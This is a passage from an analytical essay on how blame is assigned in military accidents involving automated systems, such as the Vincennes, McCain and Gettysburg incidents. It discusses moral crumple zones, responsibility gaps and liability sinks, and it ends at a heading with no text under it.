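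That report came from the Wall Street Journal. According to the military news site TWZ, the Journal cited three people familiar with the initial reports, who said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the aircraft down. TWZ could not confirm this independently, but thought it fitted the damage to one of the F-15s. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

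If this is correct, a pilot fired on the F-15s, and there is no public evidence that an automated system chose the targets or handed over a decision too late. The pilot's sensors or IFF may have been misleading. CENTCOM said in its first statement that the cause was still under investigation. Unlike in Elish's examples, some of the early blame went to a machine, possibly the wrong one.

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16, but the military had not publicly explained how the mistake happened or identified the other aircraft (Frank, 2026, *Pentagon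 Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*). It had not reported any automation failure or blamed anyone by name, and the investigation was continuing.

The Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said there was nothing friendly about friendly fire and that the troops deserved accurate terminology. Frank thought it unclear whether the change reflected greater precision or a different way of presenting these accidents.

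The old term described only who had fired on whom. The new one also implies that the error lay in the choice of target, though it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine made that error. The Pentagon adopted it before investigators had explained the F-16's loss. The new term would be misleading for the Tornado's loss if people took it to mean that the crew that shot it down had broken the rules. The crew followed the rules it had, and the RAF board concluded that those rules were not good enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

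## Who was blamed when naval crews were misled by their own systems?

In both Patriot shootdowns, a computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. Three accidents on US warships had less obvious causes. The computers on USS Vincennes had the right data in 1988, but the crew misread it. In 2017, the crew of USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the ship. On USS Gettysburg in 2024, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed and the people on watch did not know. This section describes what each ship's system showed, how long the crew had to act, what investigators found and whom the Navy penalised.

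### The airliner that seemed to be diving

Vincennes was a cruiser equipped with Aegis, the US Navy's combined system of radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

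Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The airliner had climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It was inside its air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

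The F-14 label came from one bad IFF reading. To query an aircraft, an operator had to set the distance at which the equipment would listen for a reply, and this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on the large displays the captain used.

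Those displays could not show altitude in real time, so Captain Will Rogers depended on what his crew told him. The displays also showed the 20-nautical-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was less than four miles from the centre, but Rogers found this suspicious because the airliners he had seen before had kept to the middle.

The correct altitude was on smaller readouts at individual consoles. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. The tapes show that it was at 8,400 feet and then 12,950 feet. "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind," the operator said of the 7,800 feet. Another sailor remembered the same figure, which Fogarty traced to the airliner's fall. It passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

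A petty officer was calling out a falling altitude before Rogers fired, so false memories can't explain everything. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously make the evidence fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling.

*Machine Failing* discusses a later reconstruction that puts more of the blame on the software. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up the old number for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the supposed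 F-14's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the timeline doesn't show that the operator told anyone what was on the screen.

### Less than four minutes

Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a violent turn to use the other sent equipment falling in the combat information centre, where the crew worked. General George Crist, then head of CENTCOM, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

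Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed the threat, even though his air-defence adviser had asked to engage. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. But the aircraft kept coming and did not answer the ship's warnings.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The Vincennes crew trusted one another over the computer's correct data, which is the opposite of the automation bias shown by the Patriot crews, so training the Vincennes crew to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped.

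### A censure that lasted two weeks

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no action against anyone. Crist agreed about the captain, but on 5 August he issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. The adviser had told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, but had not checked the console directly in front of him, which showed it climbing.

That criticism concerns something specific the officer could have done, but he was also handling radio reports about both battles, and Fogarty thought these extra duties had made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. Reviewers also disagreed about how much time he had. Crist wrote of false warnings during the final minute and 40 seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

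Crowe also doubted that the false report had been decisive, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe recommended cancelling the letter, partly because the publicity had made a private lesson impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it on 19 August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised to modify the Aegis displays and give their operators psychological tests. The Navy disciplined nobody, though relatives of the dead later went to court.

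As with the Tornado, some of the blame fell on a dead aircrew. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran, and called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the warnings "significantly negligent". But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor that frequency, and that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

Crowe was also reviewing a report that contradicted his own public statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

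When parts of the report leaked in August, Time wrote that the blame had fallen on the men and not the machines. Some people in Washington suspected that the leak was meant to protect Aegis. A congressional aide told the magazine that without Aegis, "the carrier groups can't survive." This gives a motive for the leak but doesn't prove the suspicion. The report called Aegis's performance "excellent", but it also recommended changes to the displays, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

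Vincennes therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. Investigators attributed the shootdown to human error and cleared the technology, but also decided that the people who made the errors did not deserve punishment.

### Steering that moved between consoles

USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten of its sailors. About an hour earlier, its commander, Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew members at different consoles take over the steering. According to *Machine Failing*, the crew became confused about which console controlled which propeller. The handover was between people, but the software determined who had control and did not make that clear enough.

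The final confusion lasted only minutes, in one of the world's busiest waterways. The touchscreen controls gave the crew less physical feedback than mechanical throttles would have. The display was so crowded that the crew ignored its alerts.

Sanchez had chosen the backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards. He had become used to operating that way partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions, and the system's documentation was poor. So he controlled the choice that made the accident possible, although he may not have understood the risk. The crew had too little training on the system, and those on the bridge were acutely fatigued.

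The Navy first blamed the crew and said in its report on the collision that the software had worked as it should. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the touchscreen design had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". Both findings can be true, because software can meet its specification and still be easy to misuse. A separate Navy review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment.

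The penalties were much more one-sided than the findings. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and prosecuted members of the crew, but did not hold the officials and organisations behind the software accountable. In 2019 it announced that Northrop Grumman, the contractor that had built the system, would help simplify the touchscreens and add physical throttles.

This is the closest of the three cases to a moral crumple zone, at least in who bore the consequences of the failure. But the touchscreens lost their good reputation. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

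### Two missiles fired at returning jets

USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On 22 December 2024 the carrier's jets were returning from strikes against the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg mistook two of the returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

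Gettysburg's IFF should have identified the jets as friendly, but it had been failing on and off. Marine Corps Times reported that Link 16, the datalink that shares aircraft positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown", and observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

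A shift change had just brought in operators who did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025), so for them it was a silent failure. Others on the ship had been seeing the faults for weeks, but the information had not gone properly up the chain of command. Better communication could have made the failure known before anyone had to make a decision in seconds.

The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigation, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the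 second shot.

The captain, Justin Hodges, received the heaviest criticism, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988, Fogarty had called Rogers's decision to fire prudent, although it killed 290 people. The verdicts differ partly because Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, while the new investigators judged Hodges by all the information available.

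The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some "beyond his control", had constrained Hodges. They blamed him largely because they thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills beforehand. If he knew about the faults or should have, it is fairer to blame him for not addressing them than for what he did in the last minute. He had less control over training, since Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Hodges had also called his superiors that night to object when they reassigned the strike jets to air defence.

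Some of those superiors shared the blame. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and level of skill. Nobody that senior made a similar admission in the Vincennes report.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), was less complete. It attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up firmly when something seems wrong). It did not mention the IFF or the datalink, so a reader who saw only the summary would think the equipment had worked.

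Officials were more open with reporters the same day. One said the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, according to TWZ. Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives, so it was treating both the software and the crews as causes.

### Was the captain's departure a penalty?

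Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Marine Corps Times wrote that he "was relieved from his post" and that the Navy would not specify what "other accountability actions" it had taken. This wording implies that his removal was also an accountability action. But in the Navy, "relieved" can mean a firing or a routine replacement. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word in the routine sense and doesn't mention the shootdown.

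Navy officials said Hodges was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances, Military.com (2025) reported. It added that a ceremony at sea was uncommon, and that the Navy could not immediately say whether he had received the customary award or where he would go next. The Washington Times described his time on the ship as a standard two-year tour, but noted that the redacted report did not show whether the Navy had fired him for cause.

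A routine departure seems more likely. Hodges had taken command in February 2023 and served almost exactly two years. When the Navy fired the captain of the Truman after a collision in February 2025, it publicly cited a loss of confidence in him. It had no obvious reason to be less open about Hodges, although the shootdown was still under investigation when he left.

He may still have received some other penalty. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved, but said he felt no obligation to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't compare the penalties with how much control each person had. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability.

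### Ding's argument about procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that accidents like these begin years earlier, when the military buys software. Most military software has followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users mostly get to test it near the end, as happened with Patriot.

Ding describes three ways accidents can result when designers don't hear from operators. Designers produce confusing displays and controls. They miss dangers that would be obvious to anyone who knew how crews would really use the system. And when testing or use reveals a danger, it may be too late to fix it properly, so crews have to work around it.

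His best evidence on Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle. After the 290 deaths, Crowe asked for much the same information that Jaffe had wanted displayed.

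Jaffe was recalling the dispute decades later, knowing what had happened. Hindsight is less likely to have affected a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but its auditors had finished their interviews before the shootdown, in March 1988. They found that Aegis tests were unrealistic, partly because crews could work out roughly when a test threat would appear and from which direction.

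Ding also counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. The count is a rough measure, since many of those references defend Rogers, but it shows how little the investigators considered the people who had designed the system. Ding says that military officers usually run such inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

The McCain evidence is stronger because crews already knew about the problems. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touchscreen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own specialists in designing equipment for human use.

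Ding uses the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a contrast. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked closely with users and updated its programs often. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, programmers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. Because the tool did fail, the case is better evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs than that it prevents failures.

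The Gettysburg shootdown is a useful test of Ding's argument because it happened after he had chosen his cases. It fits the argument in that crews were in combat using software with faults that existed across the fleet. But officials did not tell reporters how the faults had got into the software, so nobody can yet trace them to a procurement decision. Ding notes that Aegis had begun moving towards continuous updates, and the Navy praised its contractors for fixing problems quickly. Faster development may mean that faults are fixed sooner but still reach ships at war.

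### Why didn't other crews have the same accident?

An obvious reply to Ding is that other crews used the same equipment without disaster, which casts doubt on blaming the software. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the recent fighting, and the IFF problem was not confined to Gettysburg. Yet Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down an American jet in that campaign.

This reply shows that the fault did not make an accident inevitable, but the success of other ships can't clear the designers, because a fault can be very dangerous even if most crews escape it. As an invented example, suppose that each of 30 ships normally has a 0.1% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft during a deployment, and a software fault raises this to 3%. The expected number of shootdowns rises thirtyfold, from 0.03 to 0.9, but about 29 of the 30 crews will still have no accident.

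The reply is better at explaining why the accident happened on one ship and not another. Gettysburg had spent little time with its carrier group, and its new watch didn't know about the fault. On Vincennes, according to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites, the officer who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Some of these differences were the crews' fault, but senior commanders had decided how much time Gettysburg spent with the group.

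The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, comes closest to a direct comparison. Fogarty recorded that its captain judged the same airliner not to be a threat. The captain considered its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. Two members of his crew had identified the plane as an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims.

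So a crew could get the right answer from similar information in the same few minutes. But Sides did not have Aegis, was not in the gun battle, and was not directly in the airliner's path. Its captain had an easier decision, and he could risk being wrong in a way that Rogers believed he could not.

Other crews may also have avoided accidents by not using the equipment as its designers intended. The sailors who switched off their touchscreens did this successfully, but Sanchez's workaround, the backup mode, helped cause the McCain collision. Ding makes a good point, because a system has a design problem if it is safe only when crews find the right workaround, even if most of them do.

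The three cases support Elish's and Ding's arguments to different degrees.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | McCain, 2017 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | Correct altitude on consoles but not on the large displays; a false F-14 label | No clear indication of who controlled steering and propellers | Friendly jets as "unknown" |
| Time available | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Minutes, after about an hour in backup mode | About a minute between launches, after weeks of faults |
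| Main finding | Human error under stress, but no negligence | Navy blamed the crew; safety board faulted the design | Captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent"; others also at fault |
| Penalties | None; one letter withdrawn | Top officers dismissed, crew members prosecuted | Undisclosed |
| Support for Elish | Partial: technology praised, crew excused | Strong: only the crew penalised | Unclear: blame shared, penalties secret |
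| Support for Ding | Good on the displays, weaker on the crew's errors | Strong: known design problems | Limited: origin of the faults unknown |

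## When does an operator deserve the blame?

Anyone who says that the Patriot officer or the McCain's crew got too much blame needs some idea of how much they deserved. Elish sets no standard for this, but philosophers have a fairly settled one that goes back to Aristotle. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

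### Control and knowledge

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides this standard into several conditions. The person must have been a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. They must have been able to foresee the consequences and, in practice, to choose differently. Even then, they deserve blame only if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A surgeon who takes a justified risk and whose patient dies may meet the first three conditions without having done anything wrong.

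In the earlier engagement example, a late request left the operator about eight seconds to decide. Suppose the display shows an incoming missile, but the target is a friendly aircraft, and the operator approves the shot. The operator helped cause the deaths and had some control, since they could have refused. But they didn't know what they were shooting at, and on the evidence in front of them, refusing meant letting a missile through.

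The shortage of time matters mostly because it excuses this ignorance. An operator with ten minutes could query the aircraft, check its flight data or call another unit, and might be negligent if they did none of these.

| | Eight seconds | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Display is correct | Some blame, if a trained person would have read it correctly at a glance | Full blame, unless something else interfered |
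| Display is wrong | Little or none | Depends on whether the operator had another source to check |

Real crews fall in between. The Patriot battery that spared the second F/A-18 had time to check the jet's flight data. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but little information, so its position was closer to the eight-second operator's than one would expect from the time alone. The air-defence adviser on Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him, so his critics had a better case for blaming him.

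Blame also depends on what the person was responsible for. Porter and colleagues imagine an operator steering a crewless ship from shore who sees that it will hit another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can change course. The ship's collision-avoidance system can't identify the other vessel, partly because salt has covered the cameras, and several sailors die. The operator isn't to blame for failing to steer, but may be to blame for not warning the other crew if that was possible. Similarly, even if the officer in charge of the watch in Gettysburg's carrier group had no fair chance to prevent the first launch, that officer would still have to explain why a ceasefire order took almost five minutes.

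### "They accepted the job"

Many participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment blamed drivers because the drivers had agreed to supervise the car. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains why this seems natural. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. If a candle burns down a house, people blame the user, but if it explodes, they blame the manufacturer, because the user did not agree to an explosion by lighting it.

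Operators therefore accept only the risks they had reason to expect, and for Patriot crews that depended on what the Army told them. The computer that classified the Tornado as a missile was in one sense working as specified. But the Army had not taught the crews that Patriot could make this mistake, so they had little reason to expect it.

Agreeing to do something also doesn't make it possible. Porter and colleagues think a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is taking over a self-driving car instantly. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about people who monitor weapons in flight, whose tasks often make human error very likely. Someone who takes such a job should make an honest effort and deserves blame for sleeping through a watch, but not for failing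 where almost anyone would have failed.

Soldiers also have less choice than drivers, who can usually leave the automation off. The argument that people deserve blame because they accepted the arrangement is stronger against those who could have refused or changed it, such as a captain who could have reported that the ship wasn't ready.

### Careless earlier, helpless later

Hardly anyone excuses a drunk driver for being unable to brake in time, because the driver chose to drink. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. A person who lacked control or knowledge at the moment of the harm can still deserve blame if they lacked it because of their own earlier choice. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on "bad, mad, and cooked" soldiers, includes tracing in her conditions for blame, holding that uninformed people are blameworthy only if they prevented themselves from being informed.

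Tracing is the best argument against excusing every operator who runs out of time. It applies to the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, who was looking at a phone, and to Sanchez, who put the McCain's steering into backup mode about an hour before the collision. The investigators' case against Hodges of the Gettysburg likewise rested largely on what he could have done about faulty equipment and his crew's skills before the shootdown.

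But tracing works only if the earlier act was a real choice and the person could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Losing concentration on a long watch usually isn't a choice. Devitt points out that British naval radar operators missed more and more signals as their watches went on, and that researchers have studied the problem since the Second World War. An organisation that relies on unbroken attention therefore can't claim to be surprised when attention lapses. Sanchez did make a choice, but he may not have been able to foresee the danger.

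By the same reasoning, tracing can continue past the operator, from an exhausted crew to whoever set the watches, and from an unpractised crew to whoever shortened the training. Those people had weeks or years to decide, so they often had more control than anyone at a console.

Luck is also a problem. Suppose a hundred operators skip the same refresher course, and only one later meets a convincing false track and makes a fatal mistake. All hundred were equally careless, but most people would blame only that one. Tracing justifies blaming that operator for skipping the course, but it doesn't obviously justify a far heavier penalty than the other ninety-nine deserve.

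### Someone has to answer to the victims

If everyone has a good excuse, the victims' families may feel that they have been left with nothing. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, the political theorist Elke Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She describes responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another. A machine can't answer to anyone, so it seems that some person must.

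But a government can answer to the victims without finding an operator guilty or punishing anyone. It can explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and fix the system. It can also punish people without answering to the victims. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to an account that Devitt quotes, 12 of the 16 personnel involved received punishments such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

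Devitt offers Kunduz as a military example of a moral crumple zone. The example fits imperfectly, because those punished included a general as well as the aircrew, and she doesn't explain how far the technology misled them. Still, the victims' representatives did not get an answer to their question from the dozen penalties.

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a loss. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who drives a remote-controlled vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society would bear the cost. A death is much harder to accept this way than a lost vehicle, but a government can compensate a family without proving anyone was at fault.

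It could also decide in advance who will be accountable. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, which is about decisions to go to war, suggests arrangements for someone to take responsibility for a machine's decisions. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, wants armed forces to have named accountability roles, alongside other safeguards. A named official would at least give victims someone to question. But an official with no power to change or withdraw the system would be another moral crumple zone.

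Good records don't settle the question of blame either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) insists that traceability is not accountability. A log can establish part of the cause by showing who pressed the button, but it provides little evidence of whether that person had a fair chance to do otherwise.

### Does blaming designers leave less for the operator?

Designers can deserve blame without the operator deserving any less. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, illustrates this with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl. He also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Beforehand, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors deserve blame for keeping him on duty,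 and that this does not lessen Green's own guilt.

So an operator can't escape blame merely by showing that the designers were also at fault. But the failures of Green's superiors didn't prevent him from knowing what he was doing or from choosing not to do it, whereas a designer who builds a misleading display keeps the operator from knowing. The operator deserves less blame because of that ignorance, and would deserve just as little if the display had failed through bad luck.

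An operator's blame should therefore depend on whether someone else's mistake changed what the operator could know or do. Bad design elsewhere in the system does not excuse an operator who ignores a correct and readable display.

Compensation does have a fixed total, the sum of the victim's losses, and somebody has to pay each part of it. That may encourage people to think about blame in the same way. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had to divide fault into percentages, so any share they took from the AI had to go to somebody else.

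### The responsibility gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines for which neither the operator nor the manufacturer seems to deserve the blame. He imagined a lift system that learned from the traffic in an office building and left an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he missed an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had been changing its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors even when it is built well. Matthias called cases like this "responsibility gaps", in which nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does.

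Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to a robot that commits what would normally be a war crime. As Schieman sets out the argument, Sparrow assumes that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for any unjustified killing. The designers built the robot to make its own decisions, so it seems unfair to blame them for a particular one. The commander ordered it into battle but didn't control what it did there. Nobody can sensibly blame the robot. Sparrow concludes that such weapons could never meet the requirements of a just war.

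An accident can involve both a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, and a moral crumple zone, where somebody is blamed unfairly. The crumple zone can then hide the gap, because a finding of operator error makes it look as if the inquiry has found the responsible person.

Having a person supervise a machine they can't check gives an inquiry someone to blame, but it doesn't give anyone the control that would make the blame fair. Matthias came close to this point in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. One could require an expert to check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program was meant for places with no expert available. Similarly, crews use automatic fire when people are too slow to approve each shot.

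The older accidents don't really involve a gap of this kind. Programmers wrote the criteria that Patriot applied to the Tornado, and some people knew about the false tracks before the invasion. Sparrow himself thought that self-guided weapons raised no new ethical questions as long as a human selected the targets. The Patriot cases are better examples of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to divide the blame fairly among them.

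Claiming that there is a responsibility gap can also protect people who deserve blame. Porter and colleagues warn that companies and officials may use the complexity and independence of an AI system to avoid blame. If investigators conclude too quickly that no human could have controlled the machine, they may never ask who decided to deploy it.

### Can ordinary war ethics place the blame?

Schieman thinks there is no responsibility gap, even for autonomous weapons. Soldiers don't fight for purely personal ends, and commanders always share responsibility for how their soldiers use force. A machine with no moral understanding is a tool, however sophisticated, and a commander must use it only where it can be expected to work acceptably.

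One of his examples is Captor, a US Navy mine of the 1970s that launched a torpedo at what sounded like a Soviet submarine. Any such system makes errors, so the Navy had to decide where and when to lay the mines to keep the risk to civilian ships acceptable. Another example is Aegis, whose fully automatic mode the Navy generally reserves for last-ditch defence. At that point people are too slow to help, and an incoming missile's flight path looks very different from a passing airliner's.

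This puts the blame on decisions that people had time to think about. The commanders who combined Patriot's automatic mode with launchers on standby had far more time to think than the tactical director did after the missile launched. If they understood the danger, or should have, the usual conditions for blame apply to them, and no new theory is needed.

Schieman is less convincing when he answers the objection that blaming commanders is unfair. He replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. But if commanders deserve blame no matter what they could have known, they become moral crumple zones too. His argument is stronger when he asks what a commander should have known. Even that can be hard to establish, since some units had not heard about Patriot's false tracks before the invasion.

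Schieman admits that the hardest cases will be machines that seem to understand more than they do. He compares them to teenagers, whom the law allows some freedoms but not others, and advises commanders to assume that a machine is less capable than it looks. This is good advice for preventing accidents, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when a properly cautious commander is still taken by surprise. It may be that nobody is, which leaves a smaller version of Sparrow's responsibility gap.

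### Commanders who hide behind the machine

So far the worry has been that people blame operators too much. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, worried instead that people who use computers to make deadly decisions won't feel responsible enough. She called the computer a potential "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do. A doctor might say that a hospital's prediction software made the decision to turn off a patient's life support. A commander might redirect a missile in flight because the computer recommended it, without the deliberation that older weapons required.

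Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused to continue when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when the person was somewhere else. These results support her point about distance more than her point about computers, for which she cites interviews with 29 male computer science students who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. In Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments, by contrast, participants who imagined working with an AI blamed themselves more. But they were imagining themselves as employees, and a commander with a career to protect might react differently.

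She also reports an experiment that gives a practical reason for holding operators to account. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors from automation bias and performed better overall. Operators who know they will never have to explain themselves might check the machine less.

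Having to explain a decision is much milder than being punished for it, though, and it helps only when people have something to check and time to check it. Cummings herself says that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer. The threat of blame couldn't have shown them that a track was false, and it might have made them hesitate over a real missile.

More recent writers have developed the same worry. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, argue that AI's appearance of precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that treating war as a calculation separates an action's consequences from "the moral weight of taking responsibility". She thinks people need time and space to reflect before they can take responsibility, and that fast weapons take this away. In her 2026 essay, she adds that the label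 "responsible AI" is so elastic that it may strip ethical thinking of substance. In her view, most of the effort goes into legal compliance, and the responsibility gap remains.

These arguments are about how technology affects people's thinking, and it would be hard to prove from an accident report that a commander had used a machine as an excuse. For example, CENTCOM blamed the Tornado's loss on its IFF, but the IFF really had failed. To tell an excuse from an explanation, an inquiry has to ask the same questions about commanders as it would about operators, including whether they chose the automatic mode and what they knew about its errors.

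The two worries are compatible, because a senior officer can cite the computer's recommendation to justify a decision and still accuse the operator of negligence for not questioning that recommendation.

### Liability sinks

Porter and colleagues also explain why blame tends to fall on the nearest person. The operator's failure to step in is usually the easiest cause to see, and stepping in was the operator's job, so people are tempted to conclude that the operator alone failed. When legal liability falls on the operator in the same way, Porter and colleagues call the operator a "liability sink", a term from earlier work on healthcare that closely resembles Elish and Hwang's "liability sponge". This happens partly because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue.

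Porter and colleagues give the medical example of a clinician who acts on a wrong recommendation from an AI tool. Designers, managers and regulators all made decisions about the tool, but they rely on the clinician as the final safeguard. The clinician's workplace may also encourage deference to AI, so the clinician can end up liable for following advice they were expected to follow. One study they cite therefore advises hospitals to use only tools that present information without making recommendations, at least until product liability law changes.

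For a weapon, this might mean showing an aircraft's speed, height and identification signals without labelling it "missile". The operator would then have a real judgment to make, and it would be fairer to hold them responsible for it. But an operator with eight seconds to decide probably couldn't make that judgment, which is why designers added the label.

### What undeserved blame does to people

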